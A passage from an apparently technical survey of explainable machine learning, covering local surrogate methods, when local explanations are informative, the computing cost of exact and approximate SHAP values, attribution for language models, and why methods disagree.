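Another response is to keep the neighbourhood and make the surrogate more flexible. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Improving Local Fidelity Through Sampling and Modeling Nonlinearity*, replaced LIME's linear model with multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS). A MARS model is a sum of hinge functions, each of which is zero on one side of a value t and a sloped straight line on the other, so the sum can bend at each t.

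A piecewise-linear surrogate with two hinges fits x³ closely. If it is flat from −h/2 to h/2 and has a slope of about 1.84h² on either side, it reaches an R² of 0.98, and its RMSE is 69% lower than the straight line's. It also gives the correct slope of 0 at x = 0 for every h. But it depends on the window, because the flat part always covers half of it. With h = 2, the surrogate is flat between x = −1 and x = 1, where the real output rises from −1 to 1.

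Shrestha and colleagues' second change was to sample directly from a ball around the input, as an earlier linear method called LEMON does, instead of sampling widely and reweighting. They first published their results in December 2025 and later extended them to five data sets (wine, diabetes, breast cancer, credit and liver disease) with 9 to 32 features. On each data set they explained a naive Bayes classifier, a random forest and a neural network, using six kernel widths. For every explanation they drew 50,000 new samples from the neighbourhood and computed the RMSE between the surrogate's probabilities and the black box's.

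On average, their method's RMSE was 64.8% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than LEMON's. LEMON uses the same sampling but a linear surrogate, so including it in the comparison separates the effect of the sampling from that of the hinges. In the first version, with three data sets, LEMON alone cut LIME's error by 50.8%, and adding the hinges brought the reduction to 69.2%, so most of the gain came from better sampling. In a few cases the hinges increased the error. For the neural network on breast-cancer data, at LIME's default width, the error was 0.228 for LEMON and 0.287 for the method with hinges.

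LIME's error in that case was 0.985, which is suspiciously high, because a surrogate that always predicted 0.5 would be within 0.5 of any probability. Part of the error probably arose because LIME fitted its line to samples spread much more widely than the ball from which the test samples came. The default width grows with the number of features, and Shrestha and colleagues themselves say that it is too large to count as local.

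Greater flexibility also makes the explanation harder to read. A LIME explanation has one number per feature. With hinges, a feature can have several slopes, and the reader has to know where each bend lies and which side of it the applicant is on. MARS can also multiply hinges together, so that the effect of income, for example, depends on savings. Shrestha and colleagues say that MARS keeps "roughly the same level of interpretability" as linear regression, but they did not test this on readers. The claim may hold for a model with two or three hinges but is unlikely to hold for one with twenty, and the fidelity figures alone don't show how many hinges were used. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses a different flexible surrogate for the same purpose. It also scores how similar the explanations of neighbouring inputs are, which fidelity doesn't measure.

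*Interpretable AI with Local Distillation* (2026) uses the local linear model itself to make the prediction. A black box guides the fit at each new input but does not give the answer, so the linear model explains each prediction exactly. The predictions are slightly less accurate than the black box's. In one test the squared error was 5.59, compared with 5.25 for the black box and 10.81 for a single linear model covering all inputs. The method doesn't show how far from the input the same linear model still holds.

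### What one explanation can rule out

People usually want an explanation to tell them something about other inputs. For example, an applicant who learns that income counted heavily will expect a higher income to help. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) worked out mathematically when such expectations have any basis.

They start from what the user already knows, expressed as a set F of functions that the model could be. After seeing the prediction at an input x₀, the user can discard every function that gives a different output there. Call the remaining set F_predict. The explanation then allows the user to discard every function that would have received a different explanation, which leaves F_explain. Now draw a random sample S of n other inputs and list all the patterns of outputs that each set allows on S. The explanation is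 *informative* if

Pr( patterns of F_explain on S are a strict subset of patterns of F_predict on S ) > 0

The explanation must have some chance of ruling out, on the sample, behaviour that the prediction alone left possible. This is a very weak requirement, since an explanation that restricts the model only in a tiny region around x₀ meets it as long as a random input has some chance of falling there.

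Many explanations still fail to rule out anything that a finite sample of the model's outputs could reveal. Suppose a user knows only that the model is differentiable, which means that it has a slope everywhere, and learns that its output and slope at 0 are both 0. Let g be any differentiable function with g(0) = 0, however steep, and consider any finite sample of other inputs. Some interval around 0 contains none of these inputs. Inside that interval, g can be altered smoothly so that its slope at 0 is 0 and its value there is unchanged. The altered function fits the explanation and agrees with g on every sampled input.

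Günther and colleagues prove similar results for other types of explanation, such as *anchors*. An anchor is a rule that defines a region around the input, given together with the share of that region that gets the same label as the input.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at the input | any differentiable function, even with a limit on its slope | the slope is limited and can only change at a limited rate |
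| SHAP values | a decision tree of any depth | the tree has a known maximum depth |
| Anchor that holds for part of its region | a decision tree of any depth | the tree has a known maximum depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | the tree has a known maximum depth |

Anchors and counterfactuals can also be informative even for these rich classes if the anchor holds for its whole region or the counterfactual is guaranteed to be the nearest one, because the user then learns the label of an entire region. Practical search methods for counterfactuals don't guarantee that they find the nearest one.

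The theorem about slopes doesn't cover LIME exactly. Günther and colleagues count LIME as a variant of slope explanation, but with a finite window it averages over a region instead of measuring the slope at a point. This averaging probably doesn't make LIME informative, because SHAP values also average over a wide region and are still uninformative for trees of unlimited depth.

Collecting more explanations doesn't help in the worst case. Günther and colleagues show that their negative results hold for any finite number of explanations (for anchors, as long as the regions don't overlap). They use the same construction, with a small adjustment to the function near each explained point. A function from a rich enough class can match all of these explanations and still take any values on a finite sample of other inputs.

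This standard is demanding because it counts only what the user can exclude with certainty. By the same standard, a user could conclude nothing about the next case from a million correct test results, since a rich class of functions also contains some that pass every test and then fail. People still rely on test results because a model that does well on a large random sample will very probably do well on similar cases. A surrogate's fidelity on fresh random samples from its neighbourhood is evidence of the same kind. Günther and colleagues leave a probabilistic version of their theory to future work. They have shown that an explanation guarantees nothing by itself, which matters in court or in a hospital. They accept that explanations can still be useful for finding bugs or exploring data.

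One way to restore the guarantee, given in the table's last column, is to limit how complicated the model can be and tell the user the limit. The other is to add a statement about stability to the explanation. For x³ at 0, the explainer could report that the slope is 0 and that, within 0.5 of 0, it changes by at most 3 for each unit of x. The output at a distance d must then lie within 3d²/2 of its value at 0. That is ±0.015 at a distance of 0.1 and ±0.375 at a distance of 0.5, so the explanation restricts the output tightly near 0 and more loosely further away.

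Someone who can only query the model cannot establish such a limit, because the model might always behave unexpectedly between the queried points. Someone with access to the model itself has to derive the limit from the model's structure or impose it during training.

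## The computing cost of exact and approximate explanations

LIME's computing time depends on how many altered copies of the input the user chooses to run through the model. With SHAP, each feature has one exact Shapley value once the user has fixed the model, the input and the background data (the sample of inputs used to fill in absent features). Computing that value can take a fraction of a second for some models and impractically long for others, so many SHAP users settle for an estimate.

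### The Shapley value of each fact

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a team's winnings among players who contribute unequally. SHAP treats the features as the players and the model's output as the winnings. A *coalition* S is a set of features that have their real values while the rest are absent, and v(S) is the model's average output when background data fill in the absent ones. With d features, the share of feature i is

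φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The sum runs over every coalition S that lacks i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction in square brackets is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. So the formula is equivalent to revealing the features one at a time, recording how much the average output changes when i is revealed, and averaging that change over all orders.

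Take the lender that approves anyone with at least two of three facts, and an approved applicant who has a steady income and savings but not the favoured postcode. All eight kinds of applicant are equally common, so v is 1/2 before the outsider reveals anything. Revealing the income alone raises it to 3/4, since only an applicant who lacks both other facts would now fail. Revealing the postcode alone lowers it to 1/4. The six possible orders give these movements:

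| Order of revealing | Income | Savings | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| income, savings, postcode | +1/4 | +1/4 | 0 |
| income, postcode, savings | +1/4 | +1/2 | −1/4 |
| savings, income, postcode | +1/4 | +1/4 | 0 |
| savings, postcode, income | +1/2 | +1/4 | −1/4 |
| postcode, income, savings | +1/4 | +1/2 | −1/4 |
| postcode, savings, income | +1/2 | +1/4 | −1/4 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **+1/3** | **+1/3** | **−1/6** |

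The base rate and the shares add up to the decision: 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/3 − 1/6 = 1, an approval.

### How the work grows

Three facts form 2³ = 8 coalitions, and the table lists v for all of them. Twenty features form 1,048,576 coalitions, and thirty form over a billion. Each v is an average over the background data. With 100 background rows, one exact explanation of a 20-feature model takes about 105 million runs of the model. At a tenth of a millisecond per run, that takes almost three hours, and 30 features would take about four months.

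There are also several versions of v, which differ in how they fill in absent features. *Baseline SHAP* copies the missing values from a single reference input. *Interventional SHAP* draws them from the background data, ignoring the revealed features. *Conditional SHAP* draws them only from inputs that match the revealed features. When features are independent, as in the table above, the interventional and conditional versions agree.

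Suppose instead that income and savings go together for 90% of applicants. Interventional SHAP then gives the applicant +0.30 for income, +0.30 for savings and −0.10 for the postcode. Conditional SHAP gives +0.27, +0.27 and −0.03, because having an income now makes savings very likely, so the postcode changes the prediction less. Baseline SHAP, with a reference applicant who has none of the three facts, gives +0.50, +0.50 and 0. These versions also differ in how hard they are to compute.

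### Where exact values are out of reach

The complexity class #P consists of problems that require counting solutions, not just deciding whether one exists. An example is counting how many of the roughly one trillion ways of choosing from forty weights give a total above a threshold. A problem is *#P-hard* if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in #P. Nobody knows a fast method for any #P-hard problem, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

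Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, proved that when features are independent, SHAP values are as hard to compute as the model's average output. The SHAP values add up to the model's output minus its average output, so subtracting their sum from the output gives the average. To compute SHAP values from averages, they calculate the average repeatedly, each time making it more likely that each feature has the applicant's value. Each result is a weighted sum of the totals for coalitions of each size, with known weights. Solving the resulting linear equations gives the totals that the Shapley formula needs.

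The average output of a linear regression is easy to find because it equals the output when every feature is set to its average. For a decision tree, it is the average of the end points' outputs, weighted by their probabilities. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, gave a direct and fast algorithm for a wide family of logical circuits that includes decision trees. The average is harder to find for a linear classifier, which approves when a weighted sum passes a threshold. If its features are coin tosses, its average output is the answer to the forty-weights question divided by the number of choices, so computing its SHAP values is #P-hard. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that the same is true for logistic regression and neural networks with sigmoid units.

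Exact SHAP values are intractable for logistic regression when they divide up the predicted *probability*, even though people often read the model directly. Logistic regression first computes log-odds, which are a weighted sum of the features, and then converts them to a probability along an S-shaped curve. A feature's share of the log-odds is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. An analyst who accepts log-odds can therefore get exact interventional values with very little computation.

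Dependence between features makes conditional SHAP much harder to compute. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that it is #P-hard when the background is an ordinary table of data. Critics had already noticed that TreeSHAP, a popular algorithm for decision trees that Lundberg and colleagues published in 2020, was incorrect as stated. The proof implies that no fast repair could make it compute exact conditional values. However, *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) points out that TreeSHAP usually computes interventional values. It proves that interventional and baseline values take polynomial time (time that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size) for decision trees and linear regression, even with many kinds of dependence between features. It also shows that even baseline SHAP is intractable for several common kinds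 of neural network.

The difficulty of computing interventional SHAP for a tree ensemble depends on how the ensemble combines its trees' outputs. Marzouk and colleagues show that the computation is tractable if the outputs add up to a score. The Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the Shapley values, so each tree can be explained separately and the results added. If the trees decide by majority vote, this shortcut fails and the problem becomes hard. So a fast explanation of a tree ensemble usually explains its score, which isn't quite the same as explaining the decision somebody received.

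Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, compared several kinds of explanation for the voting case. One is a *sufficient reason*, a smallest set of feature values that fixes the decision whatever values the other features take. For the applicant above, income and savings together are a sufficient reason.

| What the explainer computes | One decision tree | One linear classifier | Voting ensemble of either |
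|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | fast | #P-hard | #P-hard |
| Fewest features to change to flip the decision | fast | fast | NP-hard |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-hard | fast | probably harder still |

A decision tree is therefore easier to explain than a linear classifier if the user wants Shapley values, and harder if the user wants a sufficient reason. The ensembles stay hard to explain even when every member is tiny, but having few trees helps. Bassan and colleagues describe algorithms that take time proportional to about mᵏ for k trees with m end points each. Three trees with eight end points each give 512 combinations, while a hundred such trees give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. They advise practitioners who care about explanation to prefer a few deep trees to many shallow ones.

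These results all concern the worst case. The lender is a linear classifier with three equal weights, and its Shapley values would be easy to compute even if it checked a thousand equally weighted facts, because only the number of facts present would matter. More generally, Bassan and colleagues prove that linear classifiers whose weights are small whole numbers are tractable.

Arenas and colleagues also studied whether SHAP values can be approximated quickly for rules made of alternatives, such as "income and savings, or income and postcode, or savings and postcode", which is the lender's rule written out. For large rules of this form, under widely held assumptions, no fast randomised method can guarantee an estimate within a chosen percentage of the true SHAP value. Nor can a fast method always determine which of two features has the larger value. This second limit matters because people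 tend to read SHAP output as a ranking. The first result concerns error relative to the size of the value, and a tiny value may not need such precision. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 is much easier, and sampling can do it.

### Sampling coalitions

The simplest estimate averages over a random sample of orders instead of all of them. Each order requires evaluating one new coalition per feature. Suppose a feature in a 30-feature model has movements as varied as the postcode's in the table above, which are 0 in a third of the orders and −1/4 in the rest. Their standard deviation is about 0.12, so reducing the average's typical error to 0.01 takes about 139 orders, or roughly 4,200 coalitions instead of a billion. Reducing the error to 0.001 takes a hundred times as many orders, because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders.

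Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP gets the shares from a regression instead. Like LIME, it fits a linear model to the outputs for altered inputs. It looks for the shares φ that minimise

Σ π(S) × ( v(S) − v(∅) − Σ φᵢ )²

π(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ]

The inner sum covers the features in S, C(d, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size, and the shares must add up to the whole output minus the average output. The outer sum leaves out the empty and full coalitions because that condition already covers them. These weights replace LIME's kernel, so there is no kernel width to choose. They favour very small and very large coalitions, where the effect of one feature is easiest to see. With 20 features, a coalition of one feature weighs about 49,000 times as much as a coalition of ten.

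With all coalitions included, the regression gives the exact Shapley values. For the lender, the six coalitions of one or two facts have equal weights, and the best fit is again 1/3, 1/3 and −1/6. The fit is loose, with an R² of about 0.70, because the sums of these shares differ from v by 1/12 for each coalition of one fact and by 1/6 for each coalition of two. So even exact Shapley values can be a poor guide to what happens when several features are missing.

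In practice, people sample coalitions for the regression too, and they need many more coalitions than features. In *OperatorSHAP*, Stiller, Czaja and colleagues (2026) tested this on networks that simulate physical processes, where each feature is one grid cell. For one fluid-flow equation on a grid of 64 cells, Kernel SHAP with 1,024 coalitions had a median correlation of 0.999 with a reference that took much more computation. With 1,024 cells and 2,048 coalitions, the correlation was 0.05, although the software still returned a number for every cell.

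Most of the computing time is spent running the model, so it depends heavily on which model is being explained. In 2016, LIME took under 3 seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees, using 5,000 altered copies of the input. Explaining a prediction by Inception, Google's image network, took about 10 minutes. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), Kernel SHAP with 200 samples took about 3.47 seconds on an A100 GPU to explain one prediction by a text classifier fine-tuned from BERT, a small language model. This was more than 150 times as long as the prediction took, and the words with the highest scores still varied considerably with the random seed.

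Explaining predictions on small tables of data can also take a lot of computing time. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran Kernel SHAP on 9,000 consumer credit records with 100 background rows and up to 1,024 coalitions. The run took about 24 hours on one L40S GPU, or 9.6 seconds per record. The records have only ten features, so 1,024 coalitions cover every possible combination, and one explanation uses about 102,000 model outputs. The explanation is exact for those 100 background rows, but a different draw of rows can change which features rank highest. Hwang and colleagues used five draws, which multiplies the computing time by five.

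### Exact algorithms for trees and products

Exact methods avoid listing coalitions by using the structure of the model. An input reaches a given end point of a decision tree only if it passes every test on the path there. If the path tests five features, only those five affect whether an input reaches the end point, so there are 32 combinations to consider even when the data have hundreds of features. Tree algorithms also save computation by sharing work between paths, but they need access to the tree and don't work for other kinds of model.

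Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, extend this idea to any model whose output is a product of separate factors for each feature, or a sum of such products. A tree qualifies because passing every test amounts to multiplying ones and zeros. In the simplest case, a present feature j multiplies the output by uⱼ and an absent one leaves it unchanged. The sum over coalitions then becomes a single integral:

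φᵢ = (uᵢ − 1) ∫₀¹ Π ( 1 − t + t uⱼ ) dt

The product Π runs over all features except i. It comes from including each of those features with probability t, so that feature j multiplies the output by 1 − t + t uⱼ on average. Averaging over t from 0 to 1 then gives the Shapley weights.

Suppose an insurer has a base premium of 1, doubles it for smokers and triples it for people with a dangerous job. A smoker with a dangerous job pays 6. Smoking's share of the extra 5 is (2 − 1) × ∫₀¹(1 + 2t) dt = 2, and the job's share is (3 − 1) × ∫₀¹(1 + t) dt = 3. Averaging over the two possible orders gives the same shares, since smoking adds 1 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, for an average of 2.

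The expression inside the integral is a polynomial, so a standard numerical rule can integrate it exactly from its values at about d/2 points. QuadraSHAP can also calculate in advance how many points are enough to keep the error of every share below a chosen limit. Mohammadi and colleagues tested it on a model that predicts the survival of brain-tumour patients from 396,065 measurements of their DNA. On an RTX 5090 GPU, the exact calculation used 198,033 points and took 311 seconds per patient. With an allowed error of one millionth, it used at most 53 points and took 0.36 seconds, not counting the time to construct the integration rule.

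This is remarkably fast for so many features, but the model is a Cox model, which is much simpler than a neural network. It multiplies a patient's risk by a fixed factor for each unit of each measurement. The logarithm of that risk is a weighted sum, so anyone can immediately calculate each feature's share of it. QuadraSHAP is useful here because a share of the risk itself may mean more to a doctor than a share of its logarithm. It doesn't provide the same fast calculation for a general neural network, whose output doesn't separate into factors for each feature.

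### Training a model to produce explanations

An *amortised explainer* is a second model that someone trains once to output all the shares in a single pass. FastSHAP, which appeared in 2022, trains a network Φ to minimise Kernel SHAP's squared error averaged over many inputs x:

average over x and S of ( vₓ(S) − vₓ(∅) − Σ Φᵢ(x) )²

Here the inner sum again covers the features in S, and training samples coalitions according to Kernel SHAP's weights. It doesn't require correct Shapley values as training targets, because a network that reached the lowest possible error would output them. Other researchers train explainers on quick, noisy estimates of Shapley values, whose errors partly cancel over many examples.

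The user gives up two things: a large payment at the start, and any assurance that a particular explanation is right. Whether the payment is worthwhile is a matter of division:

break-even number = training time / (time per explanation without the explainer − time with it)

Suppose that training an explainer for the credit model above takes 10 hours (36,000 seconds), including the model runs needed for training, and that each explanation then takes almost no time. Kernel SHAP took 9.6 seconds per record, so the explainer saves time after about 3,750 explanations. The run of 9,000 records would take just over 10 hours instead of 24. But a lender that handles 1,000 applications a month and replaces its model every three months would never save time this way, because each new model needs a new explainer. If the alternative were an exact method that took 0.36 seconds per record, the explainer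 would save time only after 100,000 explanations.

OperatorSHAP is an amortised explainer that works on grids of different sizes and shapes. Stiller and colleagues found that it had to produce between 11,000 and 370,000 explanations before it needed fewer total runs of the explained model than the method it replaced. The number depended on the physical problem and the method replaced. They acknowledge that few people outside industry need that many explanations of an unchanged model.

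Once OperatorSHAP was trained, sampling methods needed about 950 times its running time to match its fidelity on one problem, and about 3,600 times on another, using one thread of an Intel Xeon processor. Another method, *integrated gradients*, adds up the model's slopes along a straight path from a reference input to the real one. Where it matched OperatorSHAP's fidelity, it took 1.5 to 1.9 times as long and needed no training. It failed completely when the output was a yes-or-no decision, because the slopes of such an output are zero almost everywhere. The largest speed-ups are therefore over sampling, and a user with access to the model's gradients may have less to gain.

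*Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) shows how an amortised explainer can go wrong. A classifier labelled a lukewarm pizza review negative. A careful SHAP calculation attributed this label to the words "not amazing", but the amortised explainer missed them and highlighted "Better than", with nothing in its output to indicate the error.

To remedy this, they use extra computing time only on the doubtful cases. They find these by either training the explainer 20 times with different random seeds and seeing where the explanations differ, or training another small model to predict the explainer's error. They then run a sampling method on the doubtful cases and combine its answer with the amortised one, using weights fitted on separate data.

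With 12 random orders on a text of 100 words, the sampling method runs the classifier 1,201 times. If it is used only on the most doubtful fifth of texts, the average falls to about 241 runs per text, including one for the amortised explainer. But finding those texts requires training 20 copies of the explainer. At the assumed 10 hours each, this raises the break-even number for the credit model from 3,750 to at least 75,000.

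How well this works depends on the data. Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured the mean squared error between amortised and high-quality explanations, first for all cases and then for the half that their method judged safest:

| Data set | All cases | Safest half |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income from census records) | 0.014 | below 0.003 |
| News (popularity of articles) | 0.032 | below 0.025 |
| Yelp (tone of reviews) | 0.11 | below 0.07 |
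| Toxigen (toxic text) | 0.032 | below 0.007 |

The detector separated good explanations from bad ones well on Adult and Toxigen but only slightly on News. On two of the data sets, the sampled explanations were worse than the amortised ones, so replacing the amortised explanations with sampled ones increased the error, but blending the two reduced it.

### Attributing a language model's output to its input

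Language models need a lot of computing for each run and take very long inputs. If every word or part of a word (a *token*) counts as a feature, a 200-token prompt has 2²⁰⁰ coalitions. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) describes FeatureSHAP, which groups tokens into meaningful pieces. Grouping 200 tokens into 8 pieces leaves 256 coalitions, but the explanation no longer shows which word within a piece mattered. Researchers who want exact values for comparison have to keep prompts small. *llmSHAP* (2025) tested methods that need less computing against exact values on prompts with four to ten features.

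Other methods give up Shapley values and use information from inside the model. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) timed several of them on film reviews, using models with 8 and 7 billion parameters. These are the average seconds per review:

| Method | What it does | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | reads off how much weight the model gives each token | 0.31 | 0.32 |
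| Saliency | computes the output's slope for each token | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients | adds up slopes along a path from a reference input | 6.45 | 9.05 |
| ReAGent | repeatedly replaces tokens and reruns the model | 17.50 | 18.70 |
| Value zeroing | blanks tokens inside the model and reruns it | 45.20 | 47.80 |

Value zeroing was the slowest method but not the most faithful. On one measure of faithfulness for the same kind of review, where higher is better, integrated gradients scored 0.745, attention 0.735 and value zeroing 0.721. Assigning random scores to the words gave 0.707, and saliency did slightly worse than that. The differences are small, so they are weak evidence for any ranking, but they give no reason to spend the extra computing time on value zeroing.

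The trade-off between fidelity and computing time is more direct for long inputs. The method in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) took 1,230 seconds for 1,000 inputs of 2,048 tokens. Splitting each input into overlapping windows reduced this to 690 seconds, but also lowered the method's score from 0.58 to 0.54 on a test that removes the most important tokens and measures the effect on the output.

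*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains a whole response, including the model's written reasoning, with two forward runs and one backward pass. The first run uses the real prompt. The second keeps the response fixed but replaces every token whose contribution is being measured with an end-of-text marker. The method then works backwards through the network to divide the difference in the response's log-probability among those tokens. An ordinary gradient would get the total wrong, because it measures the slope at a single point. For example, if a unit squares its input and the input goes from 1 to 3, the output rises by 8, but the slope at 3 is 6, which predicts a rise of 12. DeltaTrace uses the average slope between the two runs, which is 4 and correctly predicts a rise of 8.

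The shares therefore add up exactly, and for a given model the extra memory grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Liang and colleagues compared seven methods on 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks with Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model. DeltaTrace did best on ten of the tasks in a test that deletes the highest-ranked tokens first. However, it evaluates only two coalitions, all of the chosen tokens and none of them. Where two changes act jointly inside the network, a fixed rule splits the effect between them, so the results are not Shapley values for the model as a whole.

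Amortisation also works for these models. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains an explainer, Seq2SHAP, for models that answer questions about images. Seq2SHAP estimates how far each word and image region moves a model's answer towards the one it would give without the image. An image can take up over a thousand tokens, so the paper groups neighbouring patches, as FeatureSHAP groups words. Seq2SHAP needs two runs of the model and a pass through the small explainer for each explanation, while Kernel SHAP can need thousands of runs. It is 187 times faster, with little loss of accuracy.

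Computing time also depends on which output a researcher wants to explain. *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025) used H100 GPUs to study five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Attributing the models' next-word predictions to the input took about 40 hours in total. Attributing the match between their internal activity and recordings of human brains took 1,148 to 1,890 hours across the five models for each of three methods.

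## Why one prediction has several equally good explanations

Even an exact explanation may be one of several equally good ones. The explanation can change while the model and input stay the same, for four reasons: different sets of facts can each support the same decision, explanation methods measure different things, Shapley values depend on what replaces an absent feature, and many methods draw random samples. More computing time mainly reduces the variation caused by random sampling.

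### Several true reasons for one decision

A lender approves any applicant who has at least two of three things (a steady income, savings and a favoured postcode). If an applicant has all three, the approval has three sufficient reasons: income and savings, income and postcode, and savings and postcode. All three explanations are true and equally short.

*On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020), which formally defines sufficient reasons, notes that a decision can have a very large number of them. If a lender checked 30 facts and approved anyone who met any 15, an applicant who met all 30 would have 155,117,520 sufficient reasons. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that readable models have the same problem, since the number can grow exponentially even for fairly shallow trees. It concludes that a single reason is not informative enough and that a huge set of them is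 very hard to understand.

The number of explanations also depends on their kind. An applicant with an income but neither savings nor the favoured postcode has one sufficient reason for refusal, the lack of both. The same refusal has two one-step counterfactuals, because either gaining savings or moving to the favoured postcode would reverse it. Both are true, but the first is more useful to the applicant, and the second to an auditor who suspects that the lender discriminates by neighbourhood.

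Logic alone can't rank these explanations. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) points out that preferring one reason to another takes additional assumptions, such as valuing short reasons above general ones. Knowing which inputs can occur sometimes narrows the choice. If everyone in the favoured postcode had savings, the postcode alone would guarantee approval, and the applicant with all three facts would have two sufficient reasons instead of three. In both of the paper's case studies, however, constraints on the possible inputs increased the number of reasons.

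Sometimes the reasons overlap. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) describes a rejected college applicant with two sufficient reasons for the rejection. One is a low SAT score, medium grades and a failed interview, and the other is a failed essay and a failed interview. Improving the essay alone would not change the decision, because the first reason would still hold. Passing the interview would remove both reasons, so the interview is the most useful fact to mention. The lender's applicant with all three facts is harder to advise, because no single fact appears in all three reasons.

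### Methods that rank features differently

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at three American companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. They looked instead at which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

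Krishna and colleagues based six measures on these habits. Suppose two methods explain the same loan decision. One lists the top three features as income (+), savings (+) and debt (−), and the other lists them as savings (+), income (+) and debt (+).

| Measure | What it compares | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | share of top features that are in both lists | 3/3 |
| Rank agreement | share that are also in the same position | 1/3 |
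| Sign agreement | share that are in both lists with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | share with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | overall order of a chosen set of features | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | share of pairs of features in the same order | 2/3 |

They used these measures to compare LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods. The data were COMPAS scores for 4,937 defendants, German credit records for 1,000 loan applicants, news sentences and photographs. They either increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing or used well over the recommended number, so sampling error probably accounts for little of the disagreement.

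For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 14 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants (a negative rank correlation). For the top 11 words of a news sentence, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1. For photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored patches of each picture, shared 95% of their top patches. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages the slopes over noisy copies of the input) scored single pixels, and their rank correlation was 0.001.

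Two top-five lists drawn at random from the seven COMPAS features would share 71% of their entries on average. Krishna and colleagues treat feature agreement of 75% or more as only trivial disagreement, but 75% is hardly better than chance on these data. Two random rankings of the words in a 44-word sentence would have a rank agreement of about 0.02, so a score just under 0.1 is poor but above chance.

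Users can't easily avoid conflicting explanations by learning which methods disagree. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, trained 100 networks on each of three tabular data sets and 20 on news text. For each network, they ranked the ten possible pairs of five explanation methods by how much the two methods disagreed. No pair consistently disagreed most across data sets and measures of disagreement.

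To see how people choose between conflicting explanations, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 practitioners and researchers five pairs selected for strong disagreement. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time and the gradient times input method only 7.0% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

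Choosing an explanation by intuition is risky if the purpose is to find a model's faults. In Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment with wolves and huskies, someone who preferred an explanation that pointed to the animal would have missed the model's reliance on snow. Only 14 participants told Krishna and colleagues how they handle disagreements between explanations at work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way of deciding, and two suggested measuring fidelity or something similar.

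### When disagreement is harmless

Different explanation methods often answer different questions, so their answers can differ without any being wrong. Suppose a credit score is three points for each year in the applicant's job plus one point for each £1,000 of savings. An applicant has one year and £10,000, while the average applicant has four years and £9,000. Savings contribute most of the applicant's score, 10 of 13 points. But the score is below the average applicant's because of time in the job, which gives the applicant 9 fewer points, while savings give 1 more.

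| Question | Years in job | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| How many points does one more unit add? | 3 | 1 |
| How many points does the feature add compared with zero? | 3 | 10 |
| How many points does it add compared with the average applicant? | −9 | 1 |

A plain gradient, the simplest of the slope methods, answers the first question. Gradient times input and integrated gradients with a reference of zero both answer the second, and interventional SHAP answers the third. The model is simple enough to read directly and all these answers are exact, but the answers differ in order and sign. Krishna and colleagues' results fit this account. Plain gradients agreed well with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs agreed much less.

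*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) also traces the disagreement to the methods' different goals. It proves that no single method can approximate a model faithfully in every neighbourhood, so no method is best for everything. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) emphasises the reference value, which is often unstated. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) go further and argue that it is usually a mistake to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct.

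This reply accounts for much of the disagreement, but the disagreement is harmless only if readers know which question each method answers. One of Krishna and colleagues' interviewees had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against the denial in another. The interviewee concluded that the prediction could be trusted under the first explanation but not under the second. Both explanations could have been right, as the example of years in a job shows. The reply also doesn't apply to two runs of the same method that are supposed to estimate the same number.

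### What replaces an absent feature

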